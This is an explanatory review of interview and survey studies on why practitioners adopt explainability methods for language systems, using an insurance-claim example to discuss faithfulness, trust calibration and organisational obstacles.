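# Why practitioners adopt explainability methods in language applications, and what they expect explanations to do

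## What is an explanation of a language system, and who might want one?

Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain a computer system's outputs to the people who build it, use it, oversee it or are affected by it. It matters most for systems that learn from examples, because nobody wrote the rules they follow. Many of these systems are language applications, which draw on a research field called natural language processing (NLP). Some sort texts into categories, as when a moderation tool marks a comment as hateful. Others extract names, dates and sums from documents, find passages that match a search, translate, or write new text, as chat assistants do. Practitioners, the people who build, deploy or maintain machine-learning systems in organisations, often add an explanation method to these applications, which is a procedure that produces information about why the model gave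 an output or how it works in general.

Older language systems had less need of added explanations. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* that the field long relied on "white box" techniques such as rules, decision trees and logistic regression. An insurer, for example, might want a model to recommend accepting or refusing written claims. In its simplest form, a logistic regression that does this is a list of words with a weight for each. The model adds up the weights of the words in the claim, plus a constant, to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability of acceptance, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This calculation is the model's entire method, so if "burst" has a weight of +1.2 and "gradually" a weight of −1.5, anyone can see which way each word moved the score and by how much.

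A modern neural network is harder to read. It turns each word into a long row of numbers, then combines these rows in layer after layer of calculations. The calculations use parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little until the outputs fit past examples. A network may have millions of parameters, and a large language model has billions. The insurer's engineers can print out every parameter if they own the model, but no single one stands for "gradual damage", and the effect of a word depends on its neighbours. "Gradually" may count against a claimant whose pipe leaked gradually but not against one who gradually dried out the carpets. This is why people call such models black boxes. Firms accept this because the newer models do the work better.

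### One claim, four questions

The insurance case has a basis in practice. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explainable language systems. One, a data scientist with ten years' experience, recalled that explanation methods had helped show why a model was "accepting or rejecting a claim".

Suppose a claim concerns water damage to a kitchen, and the model recommends refusing it. The engineer who maintains the model wants to know whether it bases its recommendations on the relevant parts of the text. She may suspect that it relies on the letterhead of a surveying firm whose clients the insurer happened to refuse often. The claims handler has to decide this afternoon whether to follow this one recommendation.

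The claimant has little interest in the model itself. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the concerns of system builders with those of people subject to a decision, who may ask whether they were treated fairly and what they could change to get a better result next time. The compliance officer has to be sure that the insurer follows equality law across many thousands of claims, including the one for the wet kitchen.

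The compliance officer may not need reasons at all. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a survey of the field organised around the people who receive explanations, Calderon and Reichart (2024) observe that a regulator might only need to know that a model performs about equally well for two groups. Comparing error rates would show this without showing why the model refused anybody. They still count such an analysis as an interpretability method, because they use the term for any approach that extracts insight into some mechanism of the system.

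For an explanation, they also require someone to communicate the insight to a stakeholder in terms the stakeholder understands. A method may produce a file with a score for every word of the claim, from which the engineer might learn a good deal and the claimant nothing. The file becomes an explanation when someone selects from it, presents it and helps the reader make sense of it.

Neither "explainability" nor "interpretability" has an agreed definition. Much of the NLP literature treats them as synonyms, as Calderon and Reichart note, while many writers on other kinds of AI distinguish them. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 people, seven of whom thought the words interchangeable. Ten associated interpretability with the model's inner workings, and ten associated explainability with its outputs. "Explainability" can cover both meanings unless a speaker distinguishes them.

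### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one output. For the kitchen claim, it might be a list of the phrases that contributed most to the refusal. A global explanation concerns the model's general behaviour, for example that late reporting and signs of gradual damage weigh most heavily towards refusal across all claims. The claimant needs a local explanation because only her own case affects her, and the handler usually needs one too. The compliance officer tends to want a global explanation. The engineer may want either, depending on whether she is investigating one strange refusal or deciding whether to release the model.

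By one count, researchers have worked mostly on local explanations, which were the subject of 46 of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed. That survey set out to cover work on justifying individual predictions, though, so the proportion probably overstates the imbalance. Local and global explanations are also less separate than their definitions suggest, because an analyst who collects local explanations for every claim in a year can sometimes average them into a global picture.

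Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post hoc explanation is computed after the prediction, for a model not designed to be understandable. For example, the engineer might delete words from the kitchen claim one at a time, rerun the model and note how much the probability of acceptance changes. A built-in explanation comes from the prediction process, as the word weights do in the logistic regression.

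Post hoc methods generally do not affect the model's performance, but some of them work by fitting a second, simpler model to imitate the first, and Danilevsky and colleagues warn that the simpler model may reach the same answers in quite different ways. A built-in approach restricts the kinds of model an engineer can use, which may lower accuracy, although Calderon and Reichart add that this does not always happen.

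Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against assuming that built-in explanations are more truthful than others, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim about a model that still has to be tested. Their example is attention, a component of many neural networks that assigns weights to the words of a text as the network processes it. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in account of what influenced the model, but later work cast doubt on this.

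### Faithful and plausible

Such a test checks for faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Say the engineer is right and the model refused the kitchen claim because of the surveyor's letterhead. An explanation that highlights "the leak had developed over several months" would seem plausible to an experienced handler, since the policy excludes gradual damage, but it would be unfaithful. A faithful explanation would highlight the letterhead, even though that would look absurd.

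An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is arguably the most dangerous combination, because it gives the user a reason to stop investigating. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning.

They also describe a fictional system that shows how easily people can mistake a useful explanation for a faithful one. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People who see the highlights make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights never reflect what influenced the model. So better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Users' approval is not evidence either, because people who could tell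 by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

It is unreasonable to expect an explanation to be perfectly faithful, because it simplifies and so loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and establish where a method is faithful enough to use. For example, a method might be faithful enough for short household claims but not for long commercial ones.

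### Four purposes

The four people in the insurance case want explanations for different purposes. A common scheme for sorting such purposes comes from *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018), a general survey of explainable AI, not one specific to language systems. It distinguishes explaining to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020) summarises each of these.

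Justifying a decision means giving grounds for it. The handler does this when she tells the claimant which statements in the claim led to the refusal, and the insurer does it when it answers a complaint or a regulator. Controlling a model means making its workings visible enough to catch its faults, as when the engineer finds that the surveyor's letterhead changes the output. Improving a model means using what one has learned to make it more accurate or efficient. For example, the engineer removes letterheads from the training data and retrains the model.

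Discovery means learning about the world from the patterns a model has picked up. Calderon and Reichart give the example of researchers who examined how a language model represented Facebook posts and identified boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal thoughts.

These purposes overlap, since an engineer who debugs a model may be both controlling and improving it. *Position* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) draws a coarser line, between explanations oriented to people and their values and explanations that serve to question and validate models, and argues that research has neglected the second kind. This division helps show how justification differs from the other three purposes. Someone who wants to justify a model hopes to satisfy an audience, while someone with one of the other purposes wants to find something out and welcomes bad news about the model. Dhaini and colleagues, however, applied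 the fourfold scheme to their interviews, where most of the stated motives fell under justification.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

People who want to justify a model's decisions often say they want users to trust it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) follows Lee and See's standard work on trust in automation in distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A user trusts the model if she believes it will serve her well in a situation where it could let her down. She relies on it if she acts on its recommendations.

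Trust and reliance can occur separately. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of hallucinations and poor mathematics in AI systems but used them anyway. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". A claims handler with eighty claims on her desk may also rely on a system she doubts because she has few alternatives.

How much people rely on a system is a poor measure of whether they rely on it appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Overreliance is accepting incorrect advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

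An invented example shows why the definition has to be this strict. A model makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and two handlers each overrule ten and follow the rest. The first overrules seven wrong recommendations and three right ones, and ends with 94 correct decisions. The second picks her ten at random. On average nine of those are right, so she ends with about 82 correct decisions, fewer than if she had accepted everything.

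Calibrated trust is the attitude that goes with appropriate reliance. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) presents Lee and See's sense of the term, in which a user's confidence matches what the system can and cannot do. Users can fail to calibrate their trust by trusting the system too much (overtrust) or too little (undertrust).

To be well calibrated, the handler needs the right overall level of confidence, and she also needs to trust the system more where it is right and less where it is wrong. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, consider a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time. Suppose an explanation reveals that it does well on burst pipes and badly on thefts. The model is no more accurate than before, but the handler can now trust it on pipes and ignore it on thefts.

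A developer may instead want explanations to increase clients' trust. One data scientist at an AI consultancy told Dhaini and colleagues that models which can explain their decisions would "reassure the clients". Increasing trust is right when handlers ignore a good model out of fear, because claimants then wait longer for worse decisions. But a firm that sells the model gains from higher trust whether or not the model is reliable, while a handler who refuses a valid claim on the model's recommendation may have to answer for it.

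Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. If a handler trusts the model because its screens look polished, her trust would survive a drop in the model's accuracy, so it is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good. On their account, explanations can properly serve trust by making a system more trustworthy, by increasing trust in a system that deserves it, or by increasing distrust in one that does not. If an explanation showed that the model relied on the surveyor's letterhead, the handler should trust the model less, at least on claims that include that firm's report.

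## What do practitioners say they want explanations for?

People who work on language systems mostly say they use explanation methods to justify a model's outputs, usually to a user or client. When researchers asked organisations what they do with explanations, they heard more about engineers looking for faults. Both findings come from small groups of volunteers, and they differ partly because of how the researchers worded their questions.

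### Fifteen interviews about language systems

Dhaini and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and the software company SAP, believe theirs is the first study of how practitioners use explainable NLP. They sought participants with at least two years' experience in that field through contacts from earlier research, referrals, and searches of LinkedIn and similar sources for companies and individuals who specialise in language technology.

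The researchers approached 94 experts for interviews. Fourteen agreed, and a referral led to a fifteenth. Nobody knows whether the people who didn't take part would have answered differently. The researchers also searched only for people with a background in explainability or interpretability, so a team that had considered explanation methods and decided against them was unlikely to be included. The interviews can show why people who use these methods say they use them, but not how common such use is.

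The conversations took place over Zoom between December 2023 and September 2024, with two researchers in each session. Participants described their work, defined the main terms and gave their reasons for using explanation methods. They then said what makes an explanation good, which methods they had used and whether these were sufficient, and finally discussed obstacles and possible remedies. They had received the questions beforehand, which gave them time to recall real projects but also to prepare answers that would reflect well on them.

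Participants came from nine countries. The study's list of participants includes five university researchers and ten people who worked in industry, most of them as data scientists. Its limitations section instead gives nine practitioners and six people from research institutions. The study does not explain the difference, which may be due to a data scientist at a start-up research and development lab who could count as either.

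Dhaini and colleagues analysed the transcripts using reflexive thematic analysis. They attached short labels, or codes, to passages relevant to their questions, grouped the codes into themes, and returned to earlier transcripts whenever they needed a new code. They settled disagreements by discussion. The method relies heavily on the researcher's judgement, and they accept that another researcher might produce different codes. They then sorted the motives into the four categories of justifying, controlling, improving and discovering. They also published a short note of each person's reasons, so readers can check the sorting.

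### Thirteen of fifteen want to justify

The totals below are from a recount of the motives that Dhaini and colleagues recorded. One person can have several purposes, so the columns add up to more than the number of people. The last row counts everyone linked to debugging in either the paper's table of motives or the accompanying text.

| Purpose | All (15) | Industry (10) | Universities (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
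| Justify | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Control | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Improve | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Discover | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Debugging mentioned as a motive | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Participants who sought explanations for justification typically wanted users to trust the model or stakeholders to accept it. Some had clients, such as doctors, who were afraid to adopt a model that gave no reasons for its predictions. Only one participant's recorded motive was compliance with regulations.

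The study's justification category is broad, though. Three of the 13 people in that category had recorded motives that don't involve satisfying anyone else. A university researcher wanted to make it easier to write policies and moderation rules. A data scientist at a small software company wanted to understand the model and extract knowledge from it, which sounds more like discovery. An engineer at a cybersecurity firm wanted to debug a model and understand it better, which the study classified as both control and justification. If justifying means giving grounds to someone else, ten is a fairer count than 13, though still a clear majority.

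The table, on the other hand, understates debugging. It links four people to debugging, but the text adds three more who wanted to know why a model had made unexpected decisions so that they could debug it. Two of them worked on machine translation and one in the legal domain. The table lists all three only under justification, with motives such as user trust or confidence in the model's outputs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* puts debugging under control, where it normally belongs. Also counting these three people under control would raise its total from five to eight.

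Seven of the ten industry participants gave debugging as a motive, while none of the five academics did. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that researchers and practitioners have much the same motives, and the numbers support this for trust but less so for debugging. One academic did say that a useful explanation would point out the data samples behind a wrong decision, and five people are too few to represent university researchers in general. Still, the practitioners seem to have had a second, more practical interest that the headline figure of 13 doesn't show.

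### What they want from an explanation, and whether they get it

The interviewers also asked how much explainability had mattered in participants' projects. They distinguished a main requirement, which is essential to the system, from an additional feature, which improves users' experience and trust. Seven people said it had been a main requirement, five said it had been an additional feature, and for the remaining three it had been neither. The examples of main requirements come from finance, medicine and matching CVs to jobs, where a wrong output can do real harm. In one medical project, the users had asked to see which features the model based its decisions on.

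Only seven of the 15 practitioners had worked on projects where explainability was essential, even though the researchers had chosen all of them for their experience with explanation methods. The share is presumably lower among language teams in general.

Participants wanted an explanation to be faithful, so that, in one researcher's words, "it actually reflects what the model does". They also wanted it to be simple enough to understand and to help with debugging. Dhaini and colleagues report that faithfulness and simplicity mattered most, but give no counts.

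Practitioners' wish for faithful explanations is a little surprising, because they mostly hoped to win somebody's trust, and a merely plausible explanation might do that too. They apparently wanted to reassure clients with something true. Doing both is harder than doing either alone, because making an explanation simple enough for a doctor or a claimant usually makes it less faithful.

When asked whether the methods they used were sufficient for their own motives and goals, 11 interviewees said no and four said yes. The study does not break this result down by goal or employer, so we can't tell whether the people seeking trust were unhappier than the people seeking faults. One of the obstacles it lists, the difficulty of judging whether an explanation is any good, may be part of the reason for the dissatisfaction. Someone who wants a faithful explanation but can't test for faithfulness has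 little basis for calling the method sufficient.

### What organisations did with their explanations

An earlier study, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), put debugging first, based on interviews with about 50 people in some 30 organisations. It covered machine learning in general, including some text moderation but also loans, insurance, healthcare and facial expression recognition.

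The larger of their two groups had about 30 people from about 20 organisations, most of which belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. Around a third were executives and half were research scientists or engineers. The rest were professors who discussed their consulting work for industry. The interviewers asked whether each organisation used explanations and, if so, what type, for whom and in what context.

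Bhatt and colleagues report that most of the explanations in use served the engineers who had built the model. Before release, an engineer would check whether the parts of the input the model relied on made sense. The people affected by a model's decisions hardly ever saw an explanation. Bhatt and colleagues give no count of deployments to support "most", but they describe eight selected examples. Five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, who are specialists with a decision to make or check. None of the eight gave explanations directly to a person affected by the decision.

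In this kind of check, organisations generally treated the judgement of subject experts as the standard for a correct explanation. But when an explanation and an expert disagree, the model may have learned something silly, or the explanation method may have misdescribed a sensible model. An organisation that simply preferred explanations its experts found reasonable would be selecting for plausibility.

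The smaller group shows what people hoped for before they had any explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models, led around 20 interviews with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use such tools. Most struggled to find out why a model performed badly on certain inputs. One, who managed 60 input features, suspected that five might work equally well. Others wanted a warning when the data reaching the released model began to differ from its training data.

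In the same interviews as the complaints about debugging, practitioners also said they wanted explanations to justify models and decisions to other people. One company in this group wanted to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another needed to answer complaints. In finance, data scientists had to get each model past internal risk and legal teams, and saw explanations as a way to show that the model was sound.

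### Does the sample explain the difference?

A third of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed were academics, which helps to explain why debugging looks like a minority concern in that study. Seven people had debugging as a motive, and all seven were among the ten industry participants. The academics don't explain why justification is so prominent, since its share hardly changes without them. Nine of the ten industry participants had it as a motive.

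Seniority does not explain the difference either. Executives would be expected to talk about customers and company principles, and they made up around a third of the larger group that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed. A research scientist in that study also felt that explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups". Yet the study did not lean towards justification, as it should have if seniority determined what practitioners want explanations for.

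The type of employer may matter more. Six of the ten industry participants in the language study worked for software companies or a consultancy, and firms that sell models have to reassure clients. A bank's own data science team has fewer outsiders to persuade, though it does have to satisfy auditors. Bhatt and colleagues do not describe the organisations they studied in enough detail to test this.

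### Motives and actual use

The wording of the questions explains more. Dhaini and colleagues asked people for their main motivations. Bhatt and colleagues also asked about motivation, but most of the questions they list concern what an organisation had done and for whom. Most of the organisations in their 2020 study used explanations solely for their own engineers and scientists, but hoped to be able to explain predictions to end users one day. Asking these organisations about their hopes would have produced different results from asking about their practice.

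A recent study of news recommendation suggests that the word "explainability" itself affects practitioners' answers. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel. Some news recommenders count as language applications because they match articles by their text, while others rely on what readers click. The interviewers asked how people debugged and tried to understand their models, and whether they had considered explainable AI tools.

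No organisation explicitly reported using explainability algorithms for any purpose, although one product manager thought the engineers there "probably use everything". Staff nonetheless had ways to explain what their systems did. Three organisations had dashboards that showed editors what the recommender was doing. One used its dashboard to catch tasteless pairings of articles. At another, a product manager used a dashboard to prove to colleagues that the system was not doing what they had asked of it. Engineers elsewhere picked a few users and checked by hand why the system had made its recommendations to them.

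When the conversation turned to explainable AI, however, many of the engineers talked about messages for readers, such as Netflix's explanations of why it suggested something. They seem to have thought of explainability as something for an audience, and of their own checks as ordinary debugging. If practitioners in other fields think the same way, interviewers who ask about motives for "explainability", as Dhaini and colleagues did, will hear more about trust. They would hear about work that nobody calls explainability if they asked about finding faults instead.

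### Has the law changed people's motives?

Bhatt and colleagues published in January 2020, and Dhaini and colleagues began their language interviews almost four years later, as the European Union was completing its AI Act. The motives they recorded show little sign that new legal duties had pushed companies from debugging towards justification. Only one of their 15 participants had compliance as a motive, and that person worked in the United States. The news organisations, which spoke to researchers later still, also put internal dashboards and debugging ahead of explanations for readers.

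Law features prominently in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German, whom they found through personal contacts and referrals. Nine participants worked for suppliers of AI systems, four in the car industry and one in policymaking. Some had a background in NLP, but the study was not specifically about language applications.

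When asked where the need for explainability came from, four of the 14 participants pointed to legal or regulatory requirements. Others mentioned clients, ethics, business decisions or the risks of the system. The paper calls law a prominent driver but acknowledges that some of its findings may be specific to Germany. The interview procedure may also have led participants to think of formal obligations, because just before each interview the researchers showed them slides about requirements engineering, the part of software development that establishes what a system must do, and its connection with explainable AI.

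The same interviewees also had to define explainability, and they divided almost evenly over whom it is for. According to the paper's summary, seven had end users in mind and eight had engineers or other technical staff, with one person in both groups. Three described explanations as a debugging tool for developers. The question of what explainability means therefore gave a result between the other two.

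### Wishes that are hard to pin down

Practitioners' answers may change so readily with the question because many have not worked out what they want. Bhatt and colleagues note that organisations lack a framework for deciding why they want an explanation. They recommend that a team identify who will receive the explanation, ask those people what they would need in order to understand, trust or contest a prediction, and establish how they will use the explanation. Someone who only reads an explanation needs less from it than someone who will use it to correct the model.

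In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at the lorry manufacturer Daimler Truck to draw up explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature they knew from their work. The participants used standard techniques, such as interviews and brainstorming, and thought aloud as they worked.

The participants disagreed about what an explanation was, what it should provide and for whom. In the brainstorming sessions, they went back to discussing familiar properties such as performance and safety. The requirements they wrote were vague, and they were unsure how to measure or verify them. When checking the requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether the explanations would help a user.

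These are early results from a single company, and a driver-assistance feature is very different from a claim classifier. Still, the difficulty is probably general. "We want users to trust the model" is a good answer to an interviewer, but an engineer who has to build something from it also needs to know which users, how much they should trust the model, and what they would have to see.

### Helpful, but not sufficient

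A survey that appeared in July 2026 seems to contradict the negative verdict on explanation methods. It is part of *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a position paper arguing that researchers keep inventing methods without first settling what explanations are for. Forty-three people answered, and the main results are based on 34 of them, leaving out nine who had used only models that are understandable by design.

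The survey paper describes its 34 respondents as researchers and practitioners, and sometimes just as practitioners. Twenty-four of them (about 71%) worked in academia and only six in industry. The results therefore reflect researchers who use explanation methods more than companies that deploy them.

Each respondent described a recent project and could tick several goals for it. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to enhance trust, 18 to debug and improve the model, and three to comply with regulations. Trust and debugging were thus almost equally common when people could choose more than one goal from a list. Understanding data is a form of discovery, a purpose that Dhaini and colleagues did not record for anyone. Its popularity here probably reflects the number of academics, and perhaps also its inclusion on the list.

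Survey respondents then answered the question, "To what extent did the XAI [explainable AI] method help in achieving your goals?" Of the 34 respondents, 15 said it had helped significantly, 11 moderately, 5 slightly and 1 not at all, while 2 found the question not applicable. So 26 thought their method had helped at least moderately, whereas 11 of the 15 people in the language interviews thought theirs insufficient.

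These results are compatible because a method can help without being enough. For example, the insurer's engineer might discover from word scores that the model relies on the surveyor's letterhead. The scores would have helped her a great deal, but they may still be insufficient because she cannot be sure they are faithful and cannot turn them into something a claimant would understand. She would count as satisfied in the survey and dissatisfied in the interviews. If we treat only "helped significantly" as roughly equivalent to "sufficient", the comparison is between 44% and 27%, a gap that means little in samples of 34 and 15.

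Differences in people's goals may explain some of the remaining difference in satisfaction. A researcher looking for patterns in a dataset has to satisfy only herself, while most of the language practitioners also had to satisfy a client or user. That would make them harder to please, though neither study reports satisfaction by goal. Survey respondents also chose which project to describe, and may have chosen one that went well. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more inclined to take part.

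The nine respondents whom the authors set aside were the most satisfied. Seven said their understandable models had helped significantly, and two said moderately. Nine people are too few to support firm conclusions, and they may have had problems that simple models could handle. But they had less reason to worry about whether an explanation matched the model, because the model served as its own explanation.

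That worry was common among the other 34. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Eight had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and five of them presumed they were because the explanations matched what they had expected to see. The complaints were much the same as in the language interviews, although this group's overall rating was much more favorable. Since 26 of the 34 reported at least moderate help and 15 did not know how to check quality, at least seven said that a method had helped them and that they could not tell whether its explanations were good.

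## Who asks for explanations inside a project, and why do some teams do without?

The people who ask for explanations change over the life of a language project, and so do their questions. Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Who needs to know what, when?*, studied these changes by interviewing 30 employees of a large technology and consulting company. All 30 had worked on a text project and had explained to someone else how AI for text works. Their projects included classifying statements in contracts, analysing customer complaints and building chatbots.

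The interviews took place in August and September 2019, before chat assistants based on large language models came into wide use. The researchers had no access to clients or end users, so they relied on TechCorp's staff to recall the clients' questions.

### Building the model

During development, the researchers and data scientists themselves ask why the model makes its predictions and what it has learned from the language. Some of TechCorp's researchers expressed what a model had learned as logical rules. For the insurer's model, such a rule might be "if the claim mentions a leak and a period of more than a month, refuse". Subject experts who worked closely with the researchers could often follow these rules, but they were far too detailed for anyone else.

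Explanations at this stage can lead directly to changes in the model. One researcher demonstrated a visual tool for inspecting attention heads, each of which applies its own set of attention weights to a text. If a head did only harm, for example by linking "he" with doctors and "she" with nurses, the researcher would "kill it and retrain".

Developers also prepare for questions nobody has asked yet. The maker of a tool that drafted standard wording for job descriptions expected users to ask, "How have you generated these?" Another researcher wondered what users might ask and whether the team would be technically able to answer. A team that picks its explanation method this early has to guess what people will want from it.

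### Showing it to the client

TechCorp typically demonstrated a base model to a client and then adapted it to the client's documents. Clients often began by asking what the AI could do, and one researcher would reply, "Well, what kind of data do you have?" Data was the main topic of these conversations. Doctors and academics at a medical school asked about the public dataset behind a model to judge whether it would work on their own records. Inspectors in a food safety project were used to detailed reports from a telephone helpline. The new system inferred cases of food poisoning from social media posts, which were sparser and noisier, so the inspectors had to check them against other sources.

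Clients also asked about compliance. One wanted to know how to tell that the model was safe to use. Developers and product managers answered such concerns by showing how they had masked and filtered personal data to meet the client's privacy requirements.

Few clients wanted the technical details. A researcher on a medical project first showed its clients a diagram of the model and some equations, but this did not work. After a few weeks, the team showed only examples and described the model in general terms. One strategist said that if TechCorp had to teach doctors AI, "we've lost the battle".

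Scores showing how much each word contributed to a single prediction would answer few of these questions. Clients wanted to know what the model had learned from and whether it would suit their work. A description of the training data, or a test on their own documents, would probably tell them more. A team that adopts word scores to win over new clients may therefore find that clients only ask about individual predictions later.

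### When the output is a surprise

Clients start asking about individual outputs once the system is running, usually ones that surprised them. One TechCorp service gave pharmaceutical companies lists of leading medical experts. Customers asked for an explanation when names they expected were missing, which could happen when the system wrongly merged different people's records. Another strategist said that explanations help distinguish the model's mistakes from decisions the user merely disagrees with.

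A third strategist observed that people who see what they expect carry on without taking much notice. If so, users will rarely question a wrong output that looks right. The claims handler would ask why the model had accepted a claim for obviously gradual damage. She would be less likely to ask why it had refused the kitchen claim, because a leak that lasted several months seems to explain the refusal. If she didn't ask, she would never learn about the surveyor's letterhead. An insurer that wants to find such faults has to examine some unsurprising outputs too.

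The person asking for explanations may also know less than the team planned for. One product manager first dealt with a specialist in the client's data science team who was supposed to know how to look after a model. In later work for the same client, responsibility passed to IT operations staff with little AI experience.

### Something the business can change

Clients also wanted explanations to help them decide what to do next. A data scientist said clients often asked whether the feature in an explanation was "something I can change in my business". If it wasn't, they wondered how knowing about it would help. The data scientist gave an example from outside language applications, the number of dependants on a loan application, which nobody can change to get a better result.

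The same demand appears in other kinds of machine learning. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, mostly about models that do not process text. At one bank, staff who dealt with borrowers wanted explanations that would help them turn a declined loan into an approved one. A data scientist in healthcare found that doctors had little use for a list of the ten most influential factors if they could not act on those factors.

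In the kitchen case, "the claim includes no plumber's report" is a useful reason because the handler can ask for a report, whereas she can do nothing about "the leak had developed over several months." But choosing only reasons that someone can act on may leave out the one that mattered most. If the model refused the claim because of the leak's duration and the explanation mentioned only the missing report, the claimant would pay for a plumber's report that would not change the decision.

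### The chart that didn't add up

Explanations can also fail because of how they are presented. One TechCorp product manager showed business users a chart of percentages made with LIME, a popular method that scores parts of the input by their influence on one prediction. The users found the chart confusing, complained that the figures did not add up to the model's confidence rating, and asked for "just a text summary".

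Their complaint was sensible, but LIME's scores are not shares of the model's confidence and need not add up to it. A summary in words would hide the mismatch without correcting the misunderstanding. Somebody would also have to decide which scores to mention and how to describe them.

### How much to reveal

TechCorp's staff sometimes withheld explanations because they worried about disclosing too much of the company's technology. One strategist told the interviewers, "We never sit down and explain". A data scientist who worked on sentiment models, which judge whether a text is positive or negative, described having to tell clients about a model's constraints without revealing too much about how it worked.

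Privacy was another reason for caution. In one project that analysed a workplace forum to predict employee engagement, a researcher pointed out that the features in an explanation could identify an employee or their department. A more faithful explanation might do more harm in a case like this.

Colleagues also went without explanations. One researcher thought product teams needed only the general concepts and the model's accuracy. A designer working on the interface of a tool for classifying names and other items in documents said of the model, "I don't know how that works", and was unsure what the design should include. So the person who presents a model to its users may be among those who understand it least.

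### Trust between colleagues

Explanations can affect whether colleagues trust a model and the people who built it. Hong and colleagues distinguish model builders from "model breakers", such as subject experts, product managers and auditors, who check whether a model does what it should. Builders often need their approval. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors write a document together early in the project, explaining what each input means and why using that input should not break the law.

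One data scientist in finance described winning over internal audit, legal and compliance teams by giving them charts and information they could pass on to their superiors. It took time, but as these teams grew more comfortable, the data scientist's team gained more freedom to choose models and faced less monitoring.

The data scientist earned the auditors' trust, and the company had good reason to relax its checks, only if the auditors used the charts to check the models and found the work sound. The charts may have only reassured them. Hong and colleagues heard the story from the data scientist, who benefited from the result, and they interviewed no auditors.

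A few participants suggested that including an explanation could be comforting in itself because it signalled "due diligence". A design manager worried that when enough colleagues say they trust the AI, others tend to agree and build on it, so the organisation ends up basing assumptions on other assumptions.

### Experts who still need help

Producing and reading explanations is difficult even for people who consider themselves experts. For *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), Ashtari and colleagues studied 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company. The practitioners' tasks varied, but they had nearly identical problems with interpretability methods. They struggled to formulate the problem, their investigations involved other people, and practices differed between the parts of the organisation that had to work together.

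The researchers then showed early design ideas to seven practitioners and concluded that self-described experts are "perpetual intermediates" who can benefit from regular help during their work, whatever their experience with models, tools or methods.

The difficulties they list help explain why. An engineer may know how to run LIME but not whether a list of influential words will answer the question, or whether the compliance officer will accept it. The next project brings a different question and perhaps a different model, so a single training course is unlikely to be enough, although a follow-up with seven people at one company is weak evidence about experts in general.

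Some people trust interpretability tools so much that they may not realise they need help or look for it. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021) summarises an earlier study of data scientists, not specifically in language work, who trusted the tools too much, misused them and generally could not explain the charts.

### Why newsrooms do without

Some teams never adopt explanation methods. Kareem and colleagues found no news organisation that explicitly used explainability algorithms. Many of the staff who liked the idea said they had not got round to it. Improving the existing recommender came first, and some also lacked time or had problems with their data infrastructure. One organisation had a data science team of four, all generalists because the product needed people who could work on any part of it.

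Others doubted that readers wanted explanations. An engineer recalled that only one person, an interested student, had got in touch during the recommender's first year. This is weak evidence, since readers who don't know that an algorithm chooses their articles can't ask about it. A data scientist at another organisation said the subject came up about twice a year, but thought few readers would benefit and that explanations would not set the product apart from its competitors.

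Some interviewees feared that explanations would cause trouble. Newsrooms might get complaints from readers who had been content with their recommendations, and one product manager's advice was "don't poke the bear". Another interviewee worried about overloading readers with information, and a third thought explanations could be manipulated.

One engineer saw little need for explanations because the organisation did not personalise its recommendations. A team can also avoid the need by choosing a model that is understandable by design, as nine people in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues did. Another nine combined such models with post hoc methods.

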